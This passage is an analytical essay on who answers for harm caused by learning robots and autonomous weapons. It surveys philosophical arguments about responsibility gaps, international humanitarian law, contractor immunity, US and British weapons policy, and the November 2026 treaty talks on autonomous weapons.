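| Leibo and colleagues | Selected legal duties, such as paying damages from its own fund | The duties of owners, guardians and model providers who can be found |

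### Which reasons could lapse

People don't assign responsibility to robots partly because today's robots can't revise their aims, answer for their choices or lose anything they care about, and show little sign of grasping moral reasons. All of this could change. Brey (2014) expects that some future robots may be able to deliberate about moral questions, but thinks they will probably still lack important features of human agents. If a robot did meet all the conditions for responsibility, it would be hard to justify excusing it merely because someone had manufactured it.

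Other reasons come from the purposes of blame and law, and would remain even if robots understood what they did. Someone with a broken leg would still need money for treatment. Penalties are also meant to influence the companies and armies that decide how long to test a robot, where to send it and when to withdraw it, and these organizations can go on making those decisions however capable their robots become.

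A robot with enough money of its own could compensate the people it harmed, but that would not be a reason to release its maker from liability. When a careless bus driver causes a crash, people can blame the driver and still make the bus company pay. Likewise, if a robot could be held responsible, the people who built and deployed it could still share the blame.

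## Whether autonomy leaves harm that no one answers for

If a robot doesn't deserve blame for a harm, it doesn't follow that some person does. In the bottling-plant example, perhaps nobody was to blame when an arm with a learned controller misread the cleaner's sleeve. Philosophers disagree about how common such cases will be and whether they are a reason to keep some robots out of use.

### Matthias's argument

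The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper about machines that learn. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker and its operator lose some of their ability to predict and control it.
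3. Such a machine will therefore sometimes cause harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled.
4. Nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias thinks society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so the gap will widen.

One of his examples is a rover on Mars. If a technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. If the rover instead steers itself, using pictures of ground it has crossed and a record of how hard each stretch was to cross, it may drive into a hole that looks like easy ground. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover gained the misleading experience on Mars.

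Whether premise 3 is true depends on what people have to predict. The maker of a learning lift can't predict that it will strand a particular executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, but can predict that it will sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that errors won't happen. That seems hasty, since people often deserve blame for harm they could foresee only as a probability, as when someone fires a rifle into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

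Premise 2 also fits some robots better than others. Most learned controllers now in use finished training before they were sold, so engineers can test the finished version in thousands of scenes. It may still surprise them, but they have a much better idea of how often it will.

### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who are clearly surrendering, and asks who could answer for the crime.

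- **The programmer.** If the programmer warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong people, those who used it anyway took the risk. If the weapon acted on what it had learned since, its autonomy broke the link between the programmer's work and the killing.
- **The commander.** She sent the weapon but didn't control its decisions. The more autonomous it is, the less fair it becomes to punish her for them.
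- **The weapon.** It can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the killing in it. He therefore concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not independent enough to bear the blame themselves.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than its title suggests. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that it applies only to weapons that can choose their own ends but cannot feel pain. Sparrow describes weapons that act on their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values". The drone at Zaporizhzhia, as reported, was far simpler and compared its camera images with objects it had learned to recognise.

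In a related objection, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) argue in *Lethal Military Robots* that Sparrow treats the weapon's autonomy as if it were a person's, although designers decide what tasks a robot can perform and how far its actions can vary. For example, a weapon that can learn new ways to find tanks still can't decide to join the other side.

### Different kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this is only one of four problems:

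- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved has a good excuse. A car might crash while running one company's software, which another company trained on data from thousands of drivers, and perhaps none of them could have predicted the crash.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
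- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for example because it bought its software from a company that keeps the workings secret.
- **Active responsibility.** People don't know that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A soldier may know the law and still use a new weapon illegally because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

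The distinctions matter because closing one gap can leave another open. A good data log might let a company explain why its robot hit someone without showing that anybody deserves blame. A gap in active responsibility can exist before any accident, which makes it the easiest to address.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the problem predates learning machines. Large organisations have long caused harm through many small contributions, none of them clearly culpable. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands", and machines that don't learn can raise it too. Royakkers and Olsthoorn report that in October 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa killed nine soldiers and seriously injured fourteen.

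The philosopher John Danaher added the idea of a "retribution gap" in 2016. When somebody dies, many people want to see a wrongdoer punished, and compensation doesn't satisfy them. If robots cause more of the deaths, there will be more cases in which nobody can fairly be punished. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls the objection to military robots based on this problem "no appropriate subject of punishment".

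An unsatisfied wish to punish may not be a moral problem in itself, because if nobody did wrong, nobody has escaped justice. The greater danger is probably that people will look for a scapegoat, which Danaher expects they may do.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

A natural reply to Sparrow is that nobody has to send an unpredictable weapon into battle. Royakkers and Olsthoorn point out that even a fully autonomous weapon needs people to plan the operation, set its limits and launch it. They think the commander normally remains responsible, much as she would be for a bomb dropped from high altitude.

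She may also control the outcome fairly well without controlling each act. An officer who sends out a patrol chooses the soldiers, the place and the orders, though she doesn't aim anybody's rifle. With an autonomous weapon, she can choose the area, the time limit and the type of target. If she limits it to attacking submarines for one hour in a stretch of sea where she knows there are no friendly ones, she can be fairly sure of what it won't hit, even if she doesn't know which submarine it will find.

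A commander who doesn't know how often a weapon attacks the wrong people has good reason not to use it, so if she uses it anyway, she can't plead surprise afterwards. If she knows the rate is high, using it is reckless.

In the remaining cases, the commander knew the risk and it was worth taking. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 1% death rate to a patient who would probably die without it doesn't deserve blame if the operation kills the patient. A commander may be in the same position. Blaming the commander for the decision to deploy therefore closes the responsibility gap for reckless and careless deployments, but not for reasonable ones.

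### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone accept responsibility for autonomous weapons before an army uses them. A person of high rank, such as a general or a president, would sign what they call a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, including acts that nobody could otherwise trace to her. She would also get the praise for their successes. Under their proposal, the army shouldn't use the weapons if nobody is willing to sign.

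Sparrow objected that it would be unfair to assign responsibility to a commander for decisions she didn't control. Champagne and Tonkens reply that it isn't unfair if she takes on the responsibility herself. She must know what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse; otherwise she is a scapegoat. Champagne and Tonkens argue that armed forces already have a similar arrangement, in which a captain answers for what the ship's officers do.

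The arrangement would give the signatory a strong reason to be careful. Suppose an army plans 500 missions, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The chance of at least one such outcome is about 5%. A general who faced prison for it would probably ask for a lot more testing.

But consent can't do everything Champagne and Tonkens want it to do. If a father signs a promise to go to prison for any crime his adult son commits, and the son robs a bank, the father hasn't become a robber. He may owe the bank its money, and he has agreed to be locked up, but it would be strange to resent him for the robbery. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that blame requires a causal link, and reply that automated warfare may be a good place to drop that requirement. Their proposal would give victims someone who has to explain the harm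 and suffer a penalty, but it seems not to give them someone who did it. It therefore closes gaps in accountability and punishment better than the gap in culpability.

### Gaps people already live with

Another reply is that some of these gaps are harmless. Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. People accept this, and Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that they can accept such failures from robots too. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain the view, a society that adopts a risky technology must reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as small as it can. If the failure rate is as low as technically feasible, the remaining accidents involve no injustice, even if nobody is to blame.

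The second duty is a real constraint. A robotaxi fleet might cut a city's road deaths from 40 a year to 20 while raising the number of cyclists killed from 4 to 8. The fleet would save lives overall, but cyclists could fairly complain.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they think Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. Engineers have had a long time to settle what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what counts as reasonable care for a learned system, whose behaviour may depend on several companies and its users.

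"As low as technically feasible" is also a worrying standard for weapons. The best available software for telling soldiers from farmers may be bad at it, and an army that doesn't need the software can choose not to use it. The standard is more convincing for robotaxis, because the human drivers they might replace also kill many pedestrians.

### A claimed proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that no fair division of responsibility is possible in some groups of people and AI agents. In their model, each member of the group, human or machine, receives a share of responsibility for an outcome. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

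- **Attributability.** A member gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound.** A member's share can't exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing its own action and the information it had.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The conflict arises when people and machines form a feedback loop, so that each one's actions eventually affect its own situation through the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga score a machine's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how much of what it does falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest score in the loop Λ. They argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. The shares in a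 loop of *n* members can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. (The other three axioms conflict here even without non-vacuity.) Audits and oversight boards would help only if they made the machines less autonomous.

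The final arithmetic is right, but the foreseeability bound is hard to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He could have foreseen a one-in-six chance of death, so if the gun fires and kills the stranger, the axiom limits his share of responsibility to a sixth. Nobody is responsible for the other five-sixths, although he is plainly to blame for the death and no robot was involved. The axioms can therefore conflict for rare harms whether or not anything is autonomous.

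The revolver example also undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga get that result by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which the example shows isn't always true. The limit of 1 − Λ looks doubtful as well, because a person who knows nothing about the machine's reasoning can still predict something with 95% confidence if it happens 95% of the time.

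Giving machines shares of responsibility raises another difficulty. In a loop of one person and two machines with Λ at 0.5, below the threshold, the person can bear at most half of the responsibility for those outcomes. Anyone who thinks a machine can't bear the rest will see a gap even below the threshold.

It is also unclear whether any real robots meet the theorem's conditions. None of the paper's three worked examples does. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67, and a set of government advisers has no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent with itself.

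A Waymo car and its remote agent might count as a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. But if the agent would approve of 98% of what the car does, its score can't exceed 0.02. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot no longer forms a loop with him. A swarm that keeps reacting to its commander is a better candidate. However, the proof assumes that the reactions settle into a stable pattern and that the lines of communication stay fixed, which is unlikely in a battle.

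Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Courts already do something similar when they hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm. The theorem is best read as showing that one way of counting responsibility fails.

### The moral crumple zone

An accident can also leave one person with too much blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system and its makers.

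One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the automation had done almost all the flying until it stopped working, which left them with a confusing emergency.

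Robots create many jobs that people generally do badly, such as supervising a level 2 car or checking a target in 20 seconds. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had given her one of these jobs.

The same accident can produce both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. If investigators can't find anyone clearly culpable, the person who was at the controls is convenient to blame. The "blank check" could make this worse if generals got lieutenants to sign it for them. Champagne and Tonkens require the signer to hold high rank and consent freely, but an ambitious junior officer might feel unable to refuse.

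### Whom people blame

Experiments offer some support for Elish's worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame for imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver was in charge and the secondary driver could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

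In some stories only one driver made a mistake, for instance by taking over from a driver who was driving safely and steering into the pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether it was human or machine. In other stories both drivers made mistakes: the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. When a person and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the machine less.

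Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that regulators may have to set safety rules themselves instead of leaving them to juries, because he thinks the public, and perhaps courts, would tend to let car makers off. That is plausible but goes beyond the experiment, because participants read short stories, while a jury might spend days hearing evidence about the company's testing.

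Later results are mixed. In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people about crashes of partially automated cars. Participants mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is very close to a moral crumple zone. But at about the same time, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a person did, and put more blame on the automation and its creators. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a 2025 study by Noh in which laypeople treated AI as a moral agent while denying that it was conscious.

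These findings don't necessarily conflict. People may blame a machine harshly when it causes a crash by itself and still excuse it when a human could have stepped in. If so, adding a human supervisor protects the manufacturer from blame even when the supervisor can do little to prevent a crash.

### A drone hits an ambulance

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack supply trucks on a road behind enemy lines. Two kilometres from the road, jamming cuts the link to its pilot. She has set the drone to carry on if this happens, so its software searches the road by itself, mistakes a mud-covered ambulance for a truck and hits it. Two medics die. The recognition software finished learning before the army bought it. In tests it mistook one civilian vehicle in 500 for a military truck, but all the tests took place in dry weather.

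| Position | Who answers for the deaths |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if no one could have predicted or controlled this mistake |
| Sparrow | Nobody, if the drone had chosen its own ends; since it hadn't, the commander or programmer still might |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Depends on whether the question is about blame, explanation or prevention |
| Danaher | Perhaps nobody whom it would be fair to punish, though the families may want someone |
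| Royakkers and Olsthoorn | Normally the commander; possibly the designers |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever signed for the drones in advance |
| Simpson and Müller | Nobody need be to blame, if the risk was as low as feasible and fairly shared |
| Tibebu and Shemtaga | The theorem doesn't apply, because the lost link ended any feedback loop with the pilot |
| Elish | The pilot may take the blame, though his controls were dead |
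| Awad and colleagues | If the pilot also made a mistake, the public may go easy on the drone, assuming people judge drones as they judge cars |

The test results make it hard to call the deaths unforeseeable. A drone with an error rate of 1 in 500 that passes 40 civilian vehicles during its search has a nearly 8% chance of attacking one of them. An army that sent 100 such drones should expect about eight such attacks, and more if mud makes the software less accurate.

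Somebody also chose what the drone would do when the link failed. The pilot did nothing wrong. The commander could have set the drone to abort, though that would have meant losing it and missing the attack. If she knew the error rate and knew that civilians used the road, she deserves much of the blame. If the manufacturer hid that it had tested only in dry weather, a good part of the blame shifts to the manufacturer.

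The other gaps need separate answers. The commander can explain why she sent the drone but perhaps not why the software picked the ambulance. The defence ministry may be unable to explain it to the public if the manufacturer keeps the software secret. And testing in mud may have been nobody's job.

If the facts had been different, nobody might be to blame. Suppose the tests had covered mud and found one mistake in 100,000, reliable intelligence had said the road was closed to civilians, and the trucks were carrying shells for an attack on a town. Sending the drone would then have been reasonable, and hitting the ambulance would have been terrible luck. The commander would still owe the medics' families an explanation, and her government might owe them money.

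## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon

A commander whose drone hits an ambulance and kills two medics may deserve blame without being guilty of a crime. To convict her, a prosecutor has to show which rule she broke and that she broke it with the state of mind the crime requires.

### Duties in an attack

The rules come from international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern fighting. Their fullest statement is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as custom. Anyone who attacks has three main duties:

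- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
- **Proportionality.** Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- **Precaution.** Do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm excessive.

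These duties depend on what the attacker knew or could have found out. A missile strike that kills a family isn't necessarily unlawful if careful checks had indicated that the building was a barracks. Likewise, the legality of the drone's mistaken attack on the ambulance depends largely on whether the people who sent the drone had done enough to prevent such mistakes.

Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It gives machines no duties, since machines wouldn't understand them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said before the November 2026 talks that objects can't "be held accountable when things go wrong", according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. The law therefore treats recognition software much as it treats binoculars. A commander may rely on the software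 if she has good reason to think it works well enough in the conditions of the attack.

Her judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon fires. In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's weapons unit, gives the example of a soldier who surrenders or is wounded in the meantime. He also worries that a radar-seeking munition will attack a radar at a site that civilians use too. If she can't recall the weapon, she has to allow for such changes when she sets its limits.

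### The operator's state of mind

Some prosecutions would be easy. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes a swarm that somebody has programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater. The target profile would be a written record of that person's intent, which is better evidence than prosecutors usually have when the attacker used a rifle.

The ambulance case is much harder, because the commander wanted to hit trucks. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentionally directing an attack at civilians and launching one knowing it will do them clearly excessive harm. As a general rule, the accused must mean to cause a result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase to require near certainty, so recklessness, or knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, is not enough.

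Other courts have gone further. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. National prosecutors can also bring lesser charges, such as manslaughter.

The drone had a nearly 8% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If the commander knew that and the risk was unreasonable, she might be guilty by the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but probably not by the International Criminal Court's. If an officer orders 100 such flights, the chance that at least one drone attacks a civilian vehicle is about 99.97%. He can be almost certain that it will happen, though he can't know which drone will do it or which vehicle it will attack. A prosecutor could argue that this counts as knowledge. The defence would answer that he directed every drone at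 trucks. No international court appears to have decided such a case.

Autonomy also divides knowledge among several people, but a prosecutor needs to find it in one person. The manufacturer's tester may know that nobody tried the software in mud, while the commander knows that ambulances use the road. If neither told the other, perhaps nobody knew how dangerous the attack was.

### Command responsibility

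A commander can be guilty of a crime she didn't order. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, the prosecutor must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed the crime, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished. Proving that she should have known is much easier than proving intent, so this looks like a promising way to hold someone responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack.

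However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. The drone can't commit one because it has no state of mind, and the commander can't discipline it. In the ambulance case, the pilot had lost his link to the drone and did nothing wrong, so the commander can't be held responsible this way. She could be if an operator had deliberately sent drones to a crowded market and she had known and done nothing.

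A legislature could treat the weapon as if it were a subordinate, but making reckless deployment a crime would be simpler and would fit the way commanders learn about these weapons. A commander may be surprised the first time her drones attack an ambulance, but if she reads the report and sends the same drones down the same muddy road the next day, a second attack should not surprise her. The charge would be hard to prove in an army that keeps no such reports.

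### The maker and its immunities

The medics' families might sue the manufacturer instead. They would have to prove that the drone had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, and that this caused the deaths. A defect is hard to define in learned software because even a good recognition network makes some mistakes. The families would need to show that a reasonable manufacturer would have trained or tested the network better.

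In the United States they would also face two immunities. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which arose from the death of a Marine helicopter copilot, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims about design if three things are true:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

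A manufacturer that hid that it had tested only in dry weather would probably fail the last condition. If the weapon uses a learned controller, the manufacturer might also fail the first condition, because a government may specify how often the software should be right without approving anything precise about how it decides.

The other immunity covers combat. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew made the decision to fire while using Aegis, a partly automated air-defence system. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims. American law bars suits over the military's combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the contractors, so a better argument that Aegis was defective would not have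 saved the claims.

Criminal charges against engineers are even less likely. An engineer who trains a network years before a war seldom knows about any particular crime, let alone intends to assist it.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Neither condition generally requires proof that anyone intended harm. Additional Protocol I makes a warring party responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. A government whose soldiers launch a drone therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that the drone chose the target.

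Autonomy still causes problems of proof. A drone that needs no radio link leaves no signal to trace to an operator, so it may be harder to show whose it was. To prove that the attacker neglected feasible precautions, the victims' side may need test results that only the attacker has. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators recovered code that seems to show what the drones could recognise, but it wouldn't show how often the software had been wrong in Russian tests, or whether anybody had told the operators.

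Finding a court is often the bigger obstacle. The International Court of Justice hears only states, and only those that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it ruled that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even in claims over Nazi war crimes, so a family usually can't sue a foreign state at home either. The families of those killed on the Iranian airliner got money because Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996, eight years after the plane was shot down, and paid $61.8 million for the families without admitting liability.

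### Does existing law suffice?

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic examined these routes in *Mind the Gap* (2015), found that all of them would usually fail for fully autonomous weapons, and concluded that states should ban the weapons. That year, the British Foreign Office said it saw no need for a ban because humanitarian law already regulated such weapons sufficiently. The United States, Russia and Israel still argue that existing law is enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026).

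The two sides are partly answering different questions. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that states agree humanitarian law applies to these weapons. An unlawful attack therefore remains unlawful when a machine picks the target. But a court might still not convict anyone, and the victims might not be paid.

*Mind the Gap* is most convincing about recklessness. A commander may deserve blame for taking an unreasonable risk and still fall outside the International Criminal Court's reach, so the legal gap is wider than the moral one. The same is true of an artillery officer who shells a town carelessly, so autonomy didn't create this gap. Autonomy probably widens it, though, because more of the harm will come from error rates that somebody accepted rather than shots that somebody aimed. *Mind the Gap* is less convincing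 about the drones now in use, because their operators choose the place and the settings, and a prosecutor can examine those choices.

Besides claiming that law already exists, the United States argues in a working paper for the November talks that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, and that states can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. This account comes from Actualno, a Bulgarian news site relaying a Newsweek report. Autonomous functions may turn out to reduce the risk to civilians, as Arkin hopes, but a weapon that makes fewer mistakes still makes some, and the families would have the same difficulty finding a defendant.

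### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, accepts that an autonomous weapon might cause a serious violation of humanitarian law without anybody having committed a crime. In *War Torts* (2016) she proposes to borrow from tort law, which can make people pay for harm that is not a crime. Under her proposal, a state would have to answer for serious violations its weapons cause, even if no person was guilty. In a 2022 article with the same main title, she suggests that states should also pay civilians for harm from lawful attacks.

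Payment for lawful harm would remove one of the hardest problems of proof, because a victim's family would no longer need the attacker's test records. It would also give armies a reason to test their weapons. Suppose the state owes $500,000 for each death, and 100 drones can be expected to hit eight civilian vehicles with two people in each. It would owe $8 million, or $80,000 per drone. A $1 million test programme that halved the mistakes would save $4 million in payments.

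One weakness of the proposal is that a rich army might simply pay and carry on as before. *Mind the Gap* makes a similar objection, that compensation without fault helps victims but holds nobody to account. A more serious weakness is that states would have to agree to the proposal, and those with the most autonomous weapons are resisting much milder rules. Still, most families would presumably rather have money without a finding of guilt than get neither.

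### US Directive 3000.09

National policies can specify in advance who must approve a weapon. The best known is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This doesn't mean that a person must approve each strike. The directive, like the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without such approval. If "appropriate" meant approval every time, the directive would forbid the weapons it regulates. A US paper for the 2018 Geneva talks explained that human judgement is about how, when, where and why people use the weapon, and needn't involve manual control. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences exercises judgement in this sense, though she approves none of the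 shots.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon:

- has passed realistic tests
- will keep to the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator
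- has had a legal review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, except for the legal review.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy and also a co-author of the aircraft-identification study, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (quoted in Breaking Defense). But it requires anyone who authorises or operates such a system to use appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Victims can't sue under the directive because it is an internal policy, but the reviews should leave a record of who knew about the error rate and approved the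 weapon anyway. A prosecutor would lack this evidence in the ambulance case.

The 2023 version of the directive was still current in March 2026, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

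A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Shorter testing would affect accountability as well as safety, since a commander can't be reckless about an error rate nobody has measured.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. These statements can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing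 current practice.

### The British policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), opposes weapons that would work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. This policy rules out some weapons, whereas the American directive mostly sets procedures. But people can be involved by setting the system's limits in advance, so the British policy, like the American one, doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A British and an American commander could probably use the same target-searching munition in the same way.

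Britain and the United States differ more in their international commitments. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to review the legality of every new weapon. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy, which it can change.

### The 2026 treaty talks

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its separate protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, governments and campaigners wanted quite different things:

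| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability |
| The chair of the talks | Two years to negotiate a binding protocol |
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots | One year to negotiate a protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest |
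| The Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with limits on others |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would bind |
| The United States | Five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No stated position beforehand, but earlier opposition to any binding agreement |

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* names the seven states, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives the campaigners' demand. The European position is less certain than the table suggests. Cyprus Mail attributes the account of it to a Human Rights Watch official, while WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules.

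Governments also disagreed about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Britain, Germany, Brazil and the Red Cross supported it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said that humanitarian law contains no such requirement. If a treaty required such judgment and control, a prosecutor or a claimant state could cite their absence as a breach without first proving that the attack was disproportionate.

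IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference by insisting that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state backed. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the group of governmental experts to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

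The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to produce the instrument itself. The result is close to what Britain, France and Germany reportedly wanted, and it follows the chair's timetable. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

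A large majority of states supports negotiations on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for them with 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The full Assembly had backed an earlier resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and neither the United States nor Israel voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

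Such votes aren't binding, and voting for negotiations is easier than accepting a text. By August 2026, 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A single objection can block a decision.

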